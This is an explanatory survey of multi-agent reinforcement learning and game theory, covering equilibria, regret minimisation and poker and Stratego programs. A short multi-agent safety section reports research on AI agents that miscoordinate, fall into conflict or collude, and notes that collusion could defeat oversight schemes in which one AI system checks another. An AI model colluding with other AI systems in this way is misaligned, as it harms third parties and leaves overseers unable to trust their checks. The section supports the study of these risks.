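# Game-playing agents trained by reinforcement learning, and what they show about multi-agent safety

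## Games, equilibria and learning agents

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward that scores the result, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning extends the method to settings where several agents act at once and each agent's reward depends on what the others do. Researchers usually test it on games, because the rules are exact and a computer can play millions of rounds. The most common arrangement is self-play, in which an agent trains against current or past copies of itself. Self-play has produced programs that beat the best human players of chess, Go and poker.

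An agent's high score against copies of itself does not show how well it will do against other opponents, or whether several such agents will help or harm each other. Most of the terms used to discuss both questions come from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

### States, actions and a reward for each player

The general model is the stochastic game, also known as a Markov game. It has a set of players, a set of states (each a full description of the position), a set of actions for each player, a rule that gives the probability of each next state once all players have acted, and a reward function for each player. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, usually multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. A player's policy is its rule for picking actions, in practice often a neural network that gives each action a probability, and its return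 is the discounted sum of its rewards. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, compares this definition with the standard model of a single learning agent and finds only two changes: the action and the reward each become a list with one entry per player. The paper attributes everything hard about the multi-agent case to these two changes.

The most important part of the set-up is how the players' rewards relate to each other. In a zero-sum game, such as two-player poker, the players' payoffs always add up to zero, so one player's gain is another's loss. In a common-interest game, all players receive the same reward, and these are the only games in which "the best joint policy" has an undisputed meaning. All games in between are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Markets are mixed-motive games, as are nearly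 all dealings between agents with separate owners.

Games also differ in what the players can see. Both chess players see the whole position, but a poker player cannot see the opponent's cards. In games with imperfect information, such as poker, a policy has to depend on the history of what the player has seen and done. A single agent in an uncertain environment can summarize that history as a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, without losing anything it needs to choose well. With two agents, such a belief is not enough, because the other agent acts on what it has seen and is also guessing about the first.

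Garrido-Merchán gives a small example in which two rescuers look for a victim behind one of two doors. Each receives a private signal that is right with probability 0.8, and they share a single score: 10 if both enter the right door, −10 if both enter the wrong one, and a penalty if they split up. If the penalty is 20, following the signals earns −0.4 on average, and the rescuers do best to ignore them and always enter the same agreed door, which earns 0. If the penalty is 2 and the signals are just as accurate, following them earns 5.36.

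### How a policy learns

Many learning agents, language models among them, improve by policy gradients. The agent plays some episodes with its current policy. For each action that it took, the training program computes the direction in which to move the network's parameters θ so that the action becomes more probable, and takes a small step that way, scaled by how well things went:

Δθ = α · (G − b) · ∇ log π(a | s)

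Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives action a in state s, G is the return that followed, α is the step size, and b is a baseline, an estimate of the expected return. Actions that led to returns above the baseline become more likely, and those that led to returns below it become less likely. The baseline leaves the average direction of the step unchanged but removes much of the noise. Many earlier methods train a second network to estimate the baseline. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 to train language models on mathematics, doesn't need that network. The model makes a group of attempts at the same prompt, and each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four attempts receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so the first attempt scores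 about 1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. If all four receive the same reward, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Neither recipe represents the other players, whose behaviour affects the learner only through the rewards. This does no harm if the others keep their policies fixed, because the agent then faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Its optimal policy is a best response, the policy that earns the most against the other players' given policies. If the others keep updating their policies, the problem changes with each update, and the guarantees of single-agent methods no longer apply. In independent learning, each agent maximises its own reward and treats the others as part of the environment. This is the default in much practical work, but, as Garrido-Merchán stresses, the assumption that justifies it is false whenever all the agents learn at once.

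### Best responses, equilibrium and exploitability

In a game of rock-paper-scissors with a payoff of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, an opponent plays rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2. Rock beats scissors with probability 0.2 and loses to paper with probability 0.3, so its expected payoff is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 per round. By the same calculation, scissors has an expected payoff of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 and paper 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Playing paper every round is therefore the best response. No mixture of moves does better, because a mixture's expected payoff is a weighted average of its moves' payoffs.

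A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, if players may randomise. Rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium without randomising, because every action loses to another. In its only equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability one third, and each earns 0 on average.

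In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives the same payoff, called the value of the game. A policy's exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent gains against it beyond that value. The value of rock-paper-scissors is 0. Playing rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has an exploitability of 0.3, compared with 0 for playing each a third of the time and 1 for always playing rock.

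Exploitability is a property of a single policy, whereas a win rate also depends on the opponent. Garrido-Merchán gives an example of a two-state zero-sum game whose value to the first player is 4.74. Under one pair of policies that player collects 6.71, but only because the opponent plays badly, which can't be seen from the score alone. Detecting it requires a best response, which nobody can compute exactly in a large game. Researchers instead freeze the policy, train an opponent to beat it, and treat the opponent's winnings as a lower bound, because a better-trained attacker might win more.

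### Learners that go round in circles

Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors take turns switching to the best response to the other's current policy. If one plays rock, the other switches to paper, the first then switches to scissors, the second switches to rock, and the cycle continues. Each switch raises the payoff of the player who makes it, but both policies always have an exploitability of 1, the worst possible.

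Smaller steps do not prevent this. Garrido-Merchán ran two learners that use multiplicative weights, a rule that gradually shifts probability towards actions with a good record, and started them close to equal thirds. After two thousand steps, the first learner's probability of rock had drifted from 0.4 to 0.138, and the pair's distance from equilibrium had grown from 0.036 to 1.2. This distance is the sum of two Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far apart two distributions are. Simple gradient steps also spiral outward in a continuous version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. This happens at every step size, and smaller steps only slow the spiral. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the strategies in rock-paper-scissors follow a closed orbit around the equilibrium. If a single population plays itself,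 its average payoff is exactly 0 throughout the orbit, so a plot of reward against time is a flat line, which an engineer used to single-agent training would mistake for convergence.

In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average play settles down even when their current policies do not. In fictitious play, each player best-responds to the opponent's whole record of past actions. In one run of matching pennies with twenty thousand rounds, both players showed heads 50.25 per cent of the time, very near the equilibrium half, but in any single round each played a predictable side of the coin. The policy to keep from such a run is therefore the average over time, since the latest version may be as exploitable as a policy can be. Regret minimisation, the method behind much of computer poker, relies on the same averaging. Other methods change the update so that the policy itself converges,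 for instance by evaluating the gradient one step ahead, which makes the policies spiral towards the equilibrium instead of away from it.

### What an equilibrium guarantees, and where the guarantee stops

The reason to seek an equilibrium is clearest in two-player zero-sum games. Let p and q be the first and second players' equilibrium policies, and let v be the first player's average payoff when both use them. Because q is a best response to p, no other policy earns the second player more against p. Payoffs add up to zero, so no other policy leaves the first player with less. Therefore p earns at least v on average against any opponent. By the same argument, q earns the second player at least −v. An agent that knows both policies and plays each seat equally often cannot lose on average to any opponent, because it earns at least (v − v)/2 = 0.

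Averaging over seats matters because the seats may be unequal. Suppose each player has two actions, and the first player wins 2 from the second if both choose action one, wins 1 if both choose action two, and loses 1 if they differ. At equilibrium, each player chooses action one with probability 0.4, and the first player wins an average of 0.2 per round. Even a perfect player loses this amount in the second seat, but wins it back when the players swap seats.

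An equilibrium strategy can avoid losing on average without winning much. In rock-paper-scissors, playing each move a third of the time averages zero points against an opponent who always plays rock, while always playing paper would win a point every round. But the equilibrium player doesn't need to know anything about the opponent. This includes which equilibrium the opponent has learned, because in two-player zero-sum games, policies taken from different equilibria still form an equilibrium together.

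MacQueen (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play via Polymatrix Decomposability*, shows how this breaks down outside two-player constant-sum games (zero-sum games up to a fixed bonus). His example is the battle of the sexes, in which two players each choose a or b. If both choose a, they earn 1 and 2; if both choose b, they earn 2 and 1; if they differ, both earn 0. Agreeing on either option is an equilibrium. If the first player learned a in one self-play run and the second learned b in another, each policy was optimal in training, but together they earn 0. Cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs, tests for this failure. The game also has a third equilibrium, in which each player picks its own favourite with probability 2/3. The players then choose differently five times in nine and earn an average of 2/3 each, less than the 1 either would get by agreeing to the other's favourite.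 Reporting that agents "converged to a Nash equilibrium" of this game therefore leaves open whether a player earns 2/3, 1 or 2.

With three players, zero-sum payoffs no longer guarantee that an equilibrium strategy is safe to play. Suppose the battle of the sexes gains a third player who has no choices to make and pays out whatever the other two win. All payoffs now sum to zero, but the first two players still face the same coordination problem. When all three players have choices, an equilibrium also doesn't protect one player if the other two change strategies together, because it only rules out gains from a change by a single player. MacQueen proves that a bounded form of this guarantee holds in games that are close to a set of separate two-player constant-sum games, one for each pair of players, if a further stability condition is met. There is no such result for multi-player games in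 general.

Learning in these games also has a weaker goal than Nash equilibrium, called correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over joint actions such that, if a mediator draws a joint action from it and privately tells each player only their own part, no player gains by disobeying while the others obey. In the game of Chicken, a correlated equilibrium can give the players a higher total payoff than any Nash equilibrium. Two drivers head for each other. If both swerve, they earn 6 each; if only one swerves, that driver earns 2 and the other earns 7; if neither swerves, both earn 0. The best Nash equilibrium for the pair gives them 9.33 in total. Suppose instead that a mediator tells both to swerve half of the time, and otherwise picks one at random to go straight and tells the other to swerve. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, so obeying earns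 7 and swerving would earn 6. A driver told to swerve knows that the other is twice as likely to swerve as to go straight, so either action has an expected payoff of 4.67. Neither driver gains by disobeying, and their expected total is 10.5.

Many learning rules reach only a looser version, the coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors always show the same sign, each sign a third of the time. Neither could gain by always showing rock. But a player about to show rock could win by showing paper instead, and a learner that compares its record only with fixed actions will never detect this. In training, the agents' shared history can coordinate their actions as a mediator would. MacQueen points out that an agent meeting strangers has no such history, and that policies taken individually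 from one of these mediated equilibria need not form an equilibrium.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the standard model of a conflict between private and common interest, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defection earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Each player therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both players prefer mutual cooperation. A social dilemma is a game like this, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if all do so.

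When a game is repeated, a player can make its next move depend on the other's last one. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the other player just did. Whether cooperating is the best response to tit-for-tat depends on how much the future counts (γ). Steady cooperation earns 3 in every round, for a discounted total of 3/(1 − γ). Steady defection earns 5 once and 1 in every later round. A player can also alternate, defecting to earn 5 and then cooperating for 0 so that tit-for-tat cooperates again, for a total of 5/(1 − γ²). With γ = 0.6 the three totals are 7.5, 6.5 and 7.81, so alternating is best. With γ = 0.8 they are 15, 9 and 13.9, so cooperation is best. When γ is above 2/3, two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium and cooperate for ever. A harsher policy, the grim trigger, answers one defection by defecting for good, and sustains cooperation from γ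 = 1/2. If both players know which round is the last, cooperation can't be sustained in theory, because defection is the only sensible choice in that round, therefore also in the one before, and so on back to the start.

So cooperation can be an equilibrium, but two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, however patient they are. By the folk theorem of game theory, if the players are patient enough, an equilibrium exists for almost every pair of average payoffs that mixing the four cells can produce and that gives each player more than 1. These pairs include 3 for each player, but also 4.3 for one and 1.01 for the other. Memory can therefore support either fairness or extortion, in which one player makes cooperation the other's best response while taking the larger share of the gains.

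How a pair of learning agents ends up behaving therefore depends on more than the payoffs. A policy that has no access to history can sustain only mutual defection. Garrido-Merchán observes that if agents defect in an experiment at γ = 0.4 and cooperate in another at γ = 0.6, the difference may reflect only the grim-trigger threshold between those two values. In the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, simple reciprocating strategies did better than constant cooperation or constant defection. That result is evidence about how those strategies perform against the varied field of entrants they met, and the theory gives no reason to expect the same from every population of learners.

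### Multi-agent safety

Two agents in a prisoner's dilemma can each serve their owner perfectly and still leave the owners with a payoff of 1 each, when both could have had 3. Multi-agent safety is the study of such harms, which arise from the interaction of several AI agents even if each does what its developer intended. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, argue that work on single systems will not prevent these harms, because agents that faithfully serve people with diverging interests can still end up in conflict. They sort the failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, according to the agents' objectives and whether people want them to cooperate.

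Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same objective fail to achieve it together. Hammond and colleagues illustrated this with two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model. They trained one on the American rule of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and the other on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while copies without this training failed in 2. Because the researchers built the clash into the training, the results don't measure how common such failures are. They do show that training each agent to suit its own surroundings can make a pair of agents worse at coordinating.

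Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome of a mixed-motive game that could be improved for at least one agent without making another worse off. Mutual defection, a ruined fishery and a war all qualify. They cite GovSim, a 2024 benchmark in which groups of language models shared a lake, a pasture or the right to pollute. Even the best of the fifteen models kept the resource from collapse in only 54 per cent of runs. Those models are long out of date, but newer ones face the same incentive to take more than their share, because it is part of the game.

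In the third case, the cooperation itself is the problem. AI systems collude when they cooperate in ways that other people have good reason not to want, as competing sellers do when they keep prices high at their customers' expense. Economists often use "collusion" more narrowly, to mean joint restraint among competitors that lasts because they punish any member who cheats. This is the same mechanism as tit-for-tat, but here it harms a third party. Collusion can arise without any developer intending it, because a learning agent may find that restraint increases its reward. Hammond and colleagues also worry about oversight, because several proposals for keeping AI systems safe have one system check another or argue against it, and these work only if the two do not cooperate.

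Greater ability affects these failures differently. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. But in conflict and collusion, the agents' objectives themselves conflict with the outcome people want, so more capable agents may make things worse.

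## Poker with two players and with six

In two-player poker, which is zero-sum, an equilibrium policy cannot lose on average over both seats. Researchers spent years trying to approximate such a policy in versions of the game that people play. Their programs beat leading professionals at two-player poker in 2017 and at six-player poker in 2019, although an equilibrium policy has no such guarantee with six players.

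### Regret matching

Most of these programs build on regret matching, a learning rule that the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 2000. Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, explain it with rock-paper-scissors for a dollar a round. Suppose a player shows rock, the opponent shows paper, and the player loses $1. Paper would have earned $0 and scissors $1. The regret for each action is what it would have earned minus what the player earned, so the regrets are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. In the next round, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to its regret, so the probabilities are 0 for rock, 1/3 for paper and 2/3 for scissors.

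Suppose the player then plays scissors and the opponent plays rock. This round's regrets are 1 for rock, 2 for paper and 0 for scissors. The totals become 1, 3 and 2, so the next mix is 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. Negative totals count as zero, and if no total is positive, the player picks each move with equal probability.

The rule keeps regret low because the mix is proportional to the positive totals. If the player measures regret against its mix's expected payoff, the changes in regret, weighted by the mix's probabilities, sum to zero each round. Each round's change is therefore at right angles to the list of positive totals, so by Pythagoras the squared length of that list grows by no more than the squared length of the change. In rock-paper-scissors, the squared length grows by at most 5 per round. After T rounds no total can exceed √(5T), so after 10,000 rounds no average regret can exceed about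 0.022.

This holds whatever the opponent does. Neller and Lanctot warn that an opponent who knows the rule can work out the next mix and exploit its bias. That can happen in any single round, but the losses are limited over a long run. Whatever the opponent played, at least one of the three actions would have earned a total of 0 or more if played every round, so a player with an average regret of 0.022 has lost at most 0.022 per round on average.

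### Why the average policy approaches equilibrium

Suppose both players of a zero-sum game use the rule, and after many rounds neither has an average regret above ε. Let w be the first player's average payoff, so the second player's is −w. Any fixed policy would have earned the same against the second player's changing policies as it earns against their average. The first player's low regret therefore means that no policy earns more than w + ε against the second player's average policy. Likewise, no policy earns the second player more than −w + ε against the first player's average policy, so the first player's average policy earns at least w − ε against any policy. If both players use their average policies, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching, and as ε shrinks the pair approaches equilibrium.

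The argument doesn't apply to the latest policies, which can change sharply between rounds, as the mixes above did. Neller and Lanctot call this the most often misunderstood point about the method.

### From one decision to a hand of poker

In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), Kuhn argued that the obstacle to analysing real poker was the amount of computation, and he simplified the game until he could solve it. In Kuhn poker, two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. The first player passes or bets one more chip. If the first player passes, the second also chooses whether to pass or bet. When either player bets, the other must call by matching the bet or fold and give up the pot. If nobody folds, the higher card wins the pot.

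A player choosing an action knows its own card and the actions so far. Game theorists call this knowledge an information set, and Kuhn poker has twelve of them. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which researchers at the University of Alberta introduced in 2007, runs regret matching separately at each information set. It weights each regret by the probability that the deal and the opponent's actions lead to that point, leaving out the probability of the player's own actions. The regret is called counterfactual because the calculation treats the player as if it had chosen its earlier actions to reach that decision. If regret is low at every information set, it is low for the whole game, so the average policies again approach equilibrium.

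The first player's opening move with a jack illustrates how CFR works. In the first sweep through the game, both players choose every action with equal probability. Betting the jack earns −0.5 on average, because the opponent folds half the time (+1) and calls half the time (−2). Passing earns −1.25. The equal mix of the two earns −0.875, so the regret is 0.375 for betting and −0.375 for passing. In the second sweep, the first player therefore always bets the jack. But the second player has also learned to call every bet with a queen or a king, so the bluff loses 2, whereas passing and then folding would have lost 1. This adds 1 to the regret for passing, bringing the totals to 0.375 for betting and 0.625 for passing, and in the third sweep the player bluffs with probability 0.375. The rates keep swinging from sweep to sweep, but their averages settle.

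### How often to bluff

At equilibrium, the second player bluffs with the jack exactly one third of the time after the first player passes. If the first player holds the queen and the second player bets, the pot holds three chips and the first player must add one to call, so calling is profitable if it wins more than one time in four. The second player is equally likely to hold the king or the jack, and always bets the king. Betting the jack one time in three makes one bet in four a bluff, so the first player cannot profit by always calling or by always folding.

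The first player can exploit any other rate. At equilibrium, the second player wins an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. If the second player never bluffs but otherwise keeps to the equilibrium, the first player can fold every queen to a bet, and the second player loses an average of 1/18 instead. If the second player always bluffs with the jack, the first player can call with every queen and pass with the king to invite the bluff, and the second player loses 1/6. Bluffing here follows from the sizes of the bet and the pot, and needs no theory of the opponent's psychology.

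The first player has more freedom. *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker* (Hoehn, Southey and colleagues, 2005) explains that this player can bet a king with any probability, provided that it bets a jack one third as often and adjusts how often it calls with a queen. One of its equilibrium policies never opens with a bet and so never bluffs.

### Learning the best responses

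Basic CFR visits every information set, which is impractical in real poker. Two methods from the 2010s instead use reinforcement learning to find approximate best responses, then combine those responses so that training does not cycle through the same strategies.

Johannes Heinrich and David Silver introduced neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016). As in ordinary fictitious play, each player responds to the other's average behaviour. Each agent has two neural networks. The first learns a best response by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the future reward of each action. The second learns to imitate the average of the agent's past best responses. During training, the agent mostly plays the average policy and sometimes the best response, so each agent trains against something close to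 its opponent's average behaviour. The second network provides the agent's final strategy. In their tests on Leduc poker, a game with six cards, two rounds of betting and one shared card, NFSP came near equilibrium, while ordinary Q-learning in self-play remained highly exploitable.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), keeps a collection of policies. The method plays them against each other to fill in a table of payoffs, solves that table as a game, and uses reinforcement learning to train a best response to the resulting mixture. It then adds the new policy to the collection and repeats. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can be used to train the best responses. In rock-paper-scissors, if the collection contains only rock, the best response is paper. Once it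 contains rock and paper, the equilibrium is always to play paper, so the best response is scissors. With all three, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no response beats it. In Leduc poker, PSRO initially learned faster than NFSP, but NFSP reached lower exploitability later in training.

These small games are still useful tests because a computer can calculate their exploitability exactly. Researchers usually report the average amount each player could gain by switching to a best response. *BluffJAX* (2026), a collection of fast simulators for such games, reports that random play scores 0.4583 in Kuhn poker and 2.3736 in Leduc poker. In its tests, Deep CFR, which replaces CFR's tables with neural networks, almost reached equilibrium in Kuhn poker within 100 iterations but performed poorly in Leduc. A method that works in Kuhn poker, which has twelve information sets,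 may therefore fail in Leduc, which is still tiny compared with real poker.

Recent work has also returned to policy gradients, which on their own can circle an equilibrium without reaching it. A common remedy penalises a policy for moving away from a reference policy, which is slowly updated to follow it. *NashPG* (2025) uses a version of this. The researchers calculated its exploitability exactly for Kuhn and Leduc, and estimated it with a trained attacker for larger games. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a policy-gradient method called VRPO and measures exact exploitability in games more than 10,000 times the size of Leduc. VRPO's exploitability was over 15 per cent lower than that of every policy-gradient method it was compared with, and it used about 5 per cent more computation. Language models also now generate new learning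 algorithms, as in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), where the researchers judge the algorithms by exploitability.

### Libratus

In 2015 the Alberta group announced Cepheus, a CFR program for two-player limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet. Even a perfect opponent could win only about 0.001 big blinds per hand from Cepheus (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand). No-limit hold'em allows bets of almost any size, up to all of a player's chips, and has far too many situations for this approach.

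*Superhuman AI for Heads-Up No-Limit Poker* (2018) describes Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University designed for the two-player no-limit game. Libratus first used CFR to solve a simplified game that treated similar hands as the same and allowed only some bet sizes. This produced a complete but coarse policy called a blueprint. During a hand, Libratus solved the rest of the game again in finer detail from its current position. Overnight, it added bet sizes that its opponents had used often and that the blueprint had handled poorly. Libratus learned by playing against itself, using tables of regrets rather than a neural network.

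Solving part of a game separately is risky when information is hidden. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) illustrates this with a version of matching pennies in which the first player receives 1 if both players choose heads, 2 if both choose tails, and nothing otherwise. At equilibrium, each player chooses heads with probability 2/3. If the first player recomputes its move assuming that the opponent has followed the equilibrium, heads and tails have the same expected payoff of 2/3, so every policy looks optimal, including always choosing heads. An opponent who notices that the first player always chooses heads can switch to tails, and the first player then receives nothing.

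Safe methods let the imagined opponent quit at the start of the subgame and take what it could have earned against the blueprint. The new plan must not offer the opponent more than this, so at equilibrium it is no more exploitable overall than the blueprint. Libratus used such a method and reapplied it whenever the opponent made an unexpected bet.

In January 2017, Libratus played four leading specialists in the two-player game for 20 days at a Pittsburgh casino. To reduce the effect of luck, the organisers dealt each set of cards twice, with the human and the program in swapped positions. Over 120,000 hands, Libratus won an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand, three times a margin that professionals consider large. Brown and Sandholm calculated that this result had about a 0.02 per cent probability of arising by chance.

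The match measured success against four people, not exploitability, and the two can differ greatly. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2017), Viliam Lisý and Michael Bowling used a simple search for profitable responses to attack several earlier programs of the same general kind. They found that the programs approximated equilibrium poorly, despite having done well in competitions.

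### ReBeL and learning during play

Libratus relied on its designers' knowledge of poker to decide which hands and bets to group together. ReBeL, which Brown, Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Facebook presented in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020), needed much less of this knowledge. It was based on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which trains a neural network to estimate the value of positions and uses these estimates to search ahead. In poker, a position's value depends not only on the visible cards and bets but also on which hands each player is likely to hold. ReBeL therefore represents a position as a list of probabilities, one for every hand each player might have. It calculates them from the public actions, assuming that both players' policies are known.

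During training, ReBeL solves a small part of the game with CFR, using its value network to estimate what happens beyond that part. The solution becomes a new training target for the network, and ReBeL moves on to a position at the edge of the solved part. As the network improves, the search becomes more accurate and produces better training data. Brown and colleagues proved that this process approaches equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. In a test of 7,500 hands, ReBeL beat Dong Kim, one of the four professionals who had faced Libratus, by 0.165 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.069. Listing every possible hand is practical in hold'em, which has only 1,326 two-card hands, but games with more hidden information need a learned model of the opponent's possible positions.

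Kubicek and colleagues have since used reinforcement learning for the search itself. During a game, their agent continues policy-gradient training from its current position instead of building the subgame and solving it with CFR. In Battleship, agents with this extra training won more than 80 per cent of games against an opponent without it. In small games, the training greatly improved weak blueprints, but sampling noise slightly worsened strong ones.

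They also prove that if the penalty for leaving the blueprint stays fixed, retraining can increase exploitability only by a limited amount. But the limit can be generous. With payoffs of at most 1, a penalty weight of 1 and a blueprint with an exploitability of 0.01, it allows up to 0.21. The limit applies to retraining on the whole game, and exploitability can exceed it when the agent retrains on only one part.

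### Taking advantage of weak players

Hoehn and colleagues measured how hard it is to win more than an equilibrium policy would against weak Kuhn poker opponents whose strategies stay fixed. Their faster method, which estimated how often the opponent bluffed and called, needed about 200 hands to come close to the highest possible winnings. Another, which chose among seven ready-made policies, had not come close after 900. In matches of 50 to 400 hands, it was reasonable for the program to stop exploring after about 50 hands and exploit what it had learned.

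Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, moved most of this learning into training. Their agent trains against strong players and a varied group of weak ones. It also reads a record of earlier hands against the same opponent, so it can exploit that opponent's habits without further training. In two benchmark games, it won more from weak opponents, including types it had not met in training, without doing worse against equilibrium players.

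### Pluribus and the missing guarantee

With more than two players, low regret no longer ensures a Nash equilibrium, and even a Nash equilibrium would not protect each player. Three-player Kuhn poker, which adds a fourth card, has a family of equilibria in which the second player always loses an average of 1/48 of a chip per hand. The second player can move winnings from one opponent to the other by changing how often it takes a particular action. Its own average loss stays the same, and all three players remain in equilibrium.

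Brown and Sandholm nevertheless used much the same approach for Pluribus, described in *Superhuman AI for Multiplayer Poker* (2019). Pluribus learned a blueprint for six-player no-limit hold'em through self-play with a form of CFR, which took eight days on one 64-core server. During play it searched only a few moves ahead. At the end of the search, it let each player continue with either the blueprint or one of three variants, which leaned towards folding, calling or raising. This kept Pluribus from choosing a plan that worked only if the others followed the blueprint exactly. It did not adapt to particular opponents.

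In the main test, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, from a group of 13. After a statistical correction for luck, it won 0.048 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.025. That margin is slightly less than two standard errors, so Pluribus was very probably ahead, but its true advantage could have been much smaller or larger. In another test, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus that could not communicate, and the copies won 0.032 big blinds per hand from them.

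MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, propose an explanation. Some games with many players are equivalent to a set of two-player games played at once. Each player chooses one policy, uses it against every other player, and receives the sum of the payoffs. If each of these two-player games is constant-sum, low regret for everyone again leads to a Nash equilibrium.

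That is still not enough to protect a player, as their game Offense-Defense shows. Players 1 and 2 can each attack the other or attack player 0, who can relax or defend. In one equilibrium, players 1 and 2 attack each other and player 0 relaxes. If only player 1 switched to attacking player 0, it would gain β from player 0 but lose β to player 2, so it has no reason to switch. But if both switch, player 0 loses 2β. Protecting a player also requires the players' policies to be close to equilibrium within each pair.

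MacQueen and Wright combine both requirements in a bound. In a game with n players, a policy learned in self-play earns at most (n − 1)γ + 2δ less against new opponents than it did in training. Here δ is the largest error in any player's payoff when a set of two-player games stands in for the real one, and γ is the most that any player could gain by switching policy in one of those two-player games.

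The match with pairs may not hold for every way of playing. In one of MacQueen and Wright's toy poker games, the payoffs split exactly into pairs if players never fold a winning card, but not otherwise. They therefore looked only at policies that self-play produces. They trained 900 sets of policies for three-player Leduc poker with CFR+, a faster version of CFR, and analysed them in groups of 30. On average δ was 0.009 and γ was 0.004, which limits the loss against policies from other runs to about 0.026. The worst losses they observed were, on average, about 40% of this bound. In three-player Kuhn poker, MacQueen found an even closer match, with a δ of 0.0037 and a γ of 0.00015.

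The policies were also close to equilibrium, because no player could gain more than 0.013 by switching policies. In 2010, Nick Abou Risk and Duane Szafron had reported 0.130 for ordinary CFR on the same game, which led others to believe that CFR did not find equilibria in it. MacQueen and Wright ran ordinary CFR again and got at most 0.017. For contrast, they tested a small cooperative game in which one player must signal a hidden card to two others. Separate runs learned conflicting signals, and the players could lose the entire payoff, as the bound allowed and as did happen.

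The explanation remains a conjecture for hold'em, because the game is too large for the method. The Leduc result also covers a narrow set of opponents, which all came from the same algorithm, differed only in their random starting points, and played fairly similarly. The small bound therefore does not apply to an opponent trained specifically to beat the policy, or to two players who work together against the third.

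## Stratego and large amounts of hidden information

Stratego is a two-player board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on one side of a ten-by-ten board. The players take turns moving one piece. Most pieces have a rank, from spy to marshal. The others are six bombs and a flag, which cannot move. A player sees where the enemy pieces stand but not what they are. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal both, and the lower-ranked one usually leaves the board. Capturing the enemy flag wins the game.

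Like two-player poker, Stratego is zero-sum, so an equilibrium policy cannot lose on average over both seats. But the search methods behind Libratus and ReBeL do not work in Stratego, because it has far more hidden information than poker.

### Why poker's search methods fail

In Texas hold'em, ReBeL has to track only 1,326 possible hands for each player. In Stratego, one player's pieces can start in 40!/(8! · 6! · 5! · 4! · 4! · 4! · 3! · 2!) ways, or about 1.4 × 10³³. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need more than 10¹⁶ years to check them all. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) explain in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* that the poker methods need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows. With this many possible setups, faster computers would not help much.

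Considering only the arrangements one player still thinks possible is not enough, because the opponent's best move depends on what the opponent thinks possible, which includes arrangements the player knows to be false. The opponent must also consider what the player might believe in those cases, and so on. Poker search methods usually need the whole set of situations connected in this way, called the common-knowledge set.

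In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. A player often has a million possible positions to consider, but Zhang and Sandholm (2026) calculated in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* that the common-knowledge set can contain 10¹⁸. In two-player hold'em, that set never exceeds about 1.6 million. They also show two chess positions, each after two moves by both sides, that look unrelated but are connected by nine levels of "I think that you think".

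Guessing the hidden pieces and then searching as in ordinary chess also fails. Advancing a weak piece as if it were the marshal works only if the player sometimes advances the real marshal the same way. So the value of a move depends on how often the player would make it with other pieces, just as the value of a bluff in Kuhn poker depends on how often the player bets a king.

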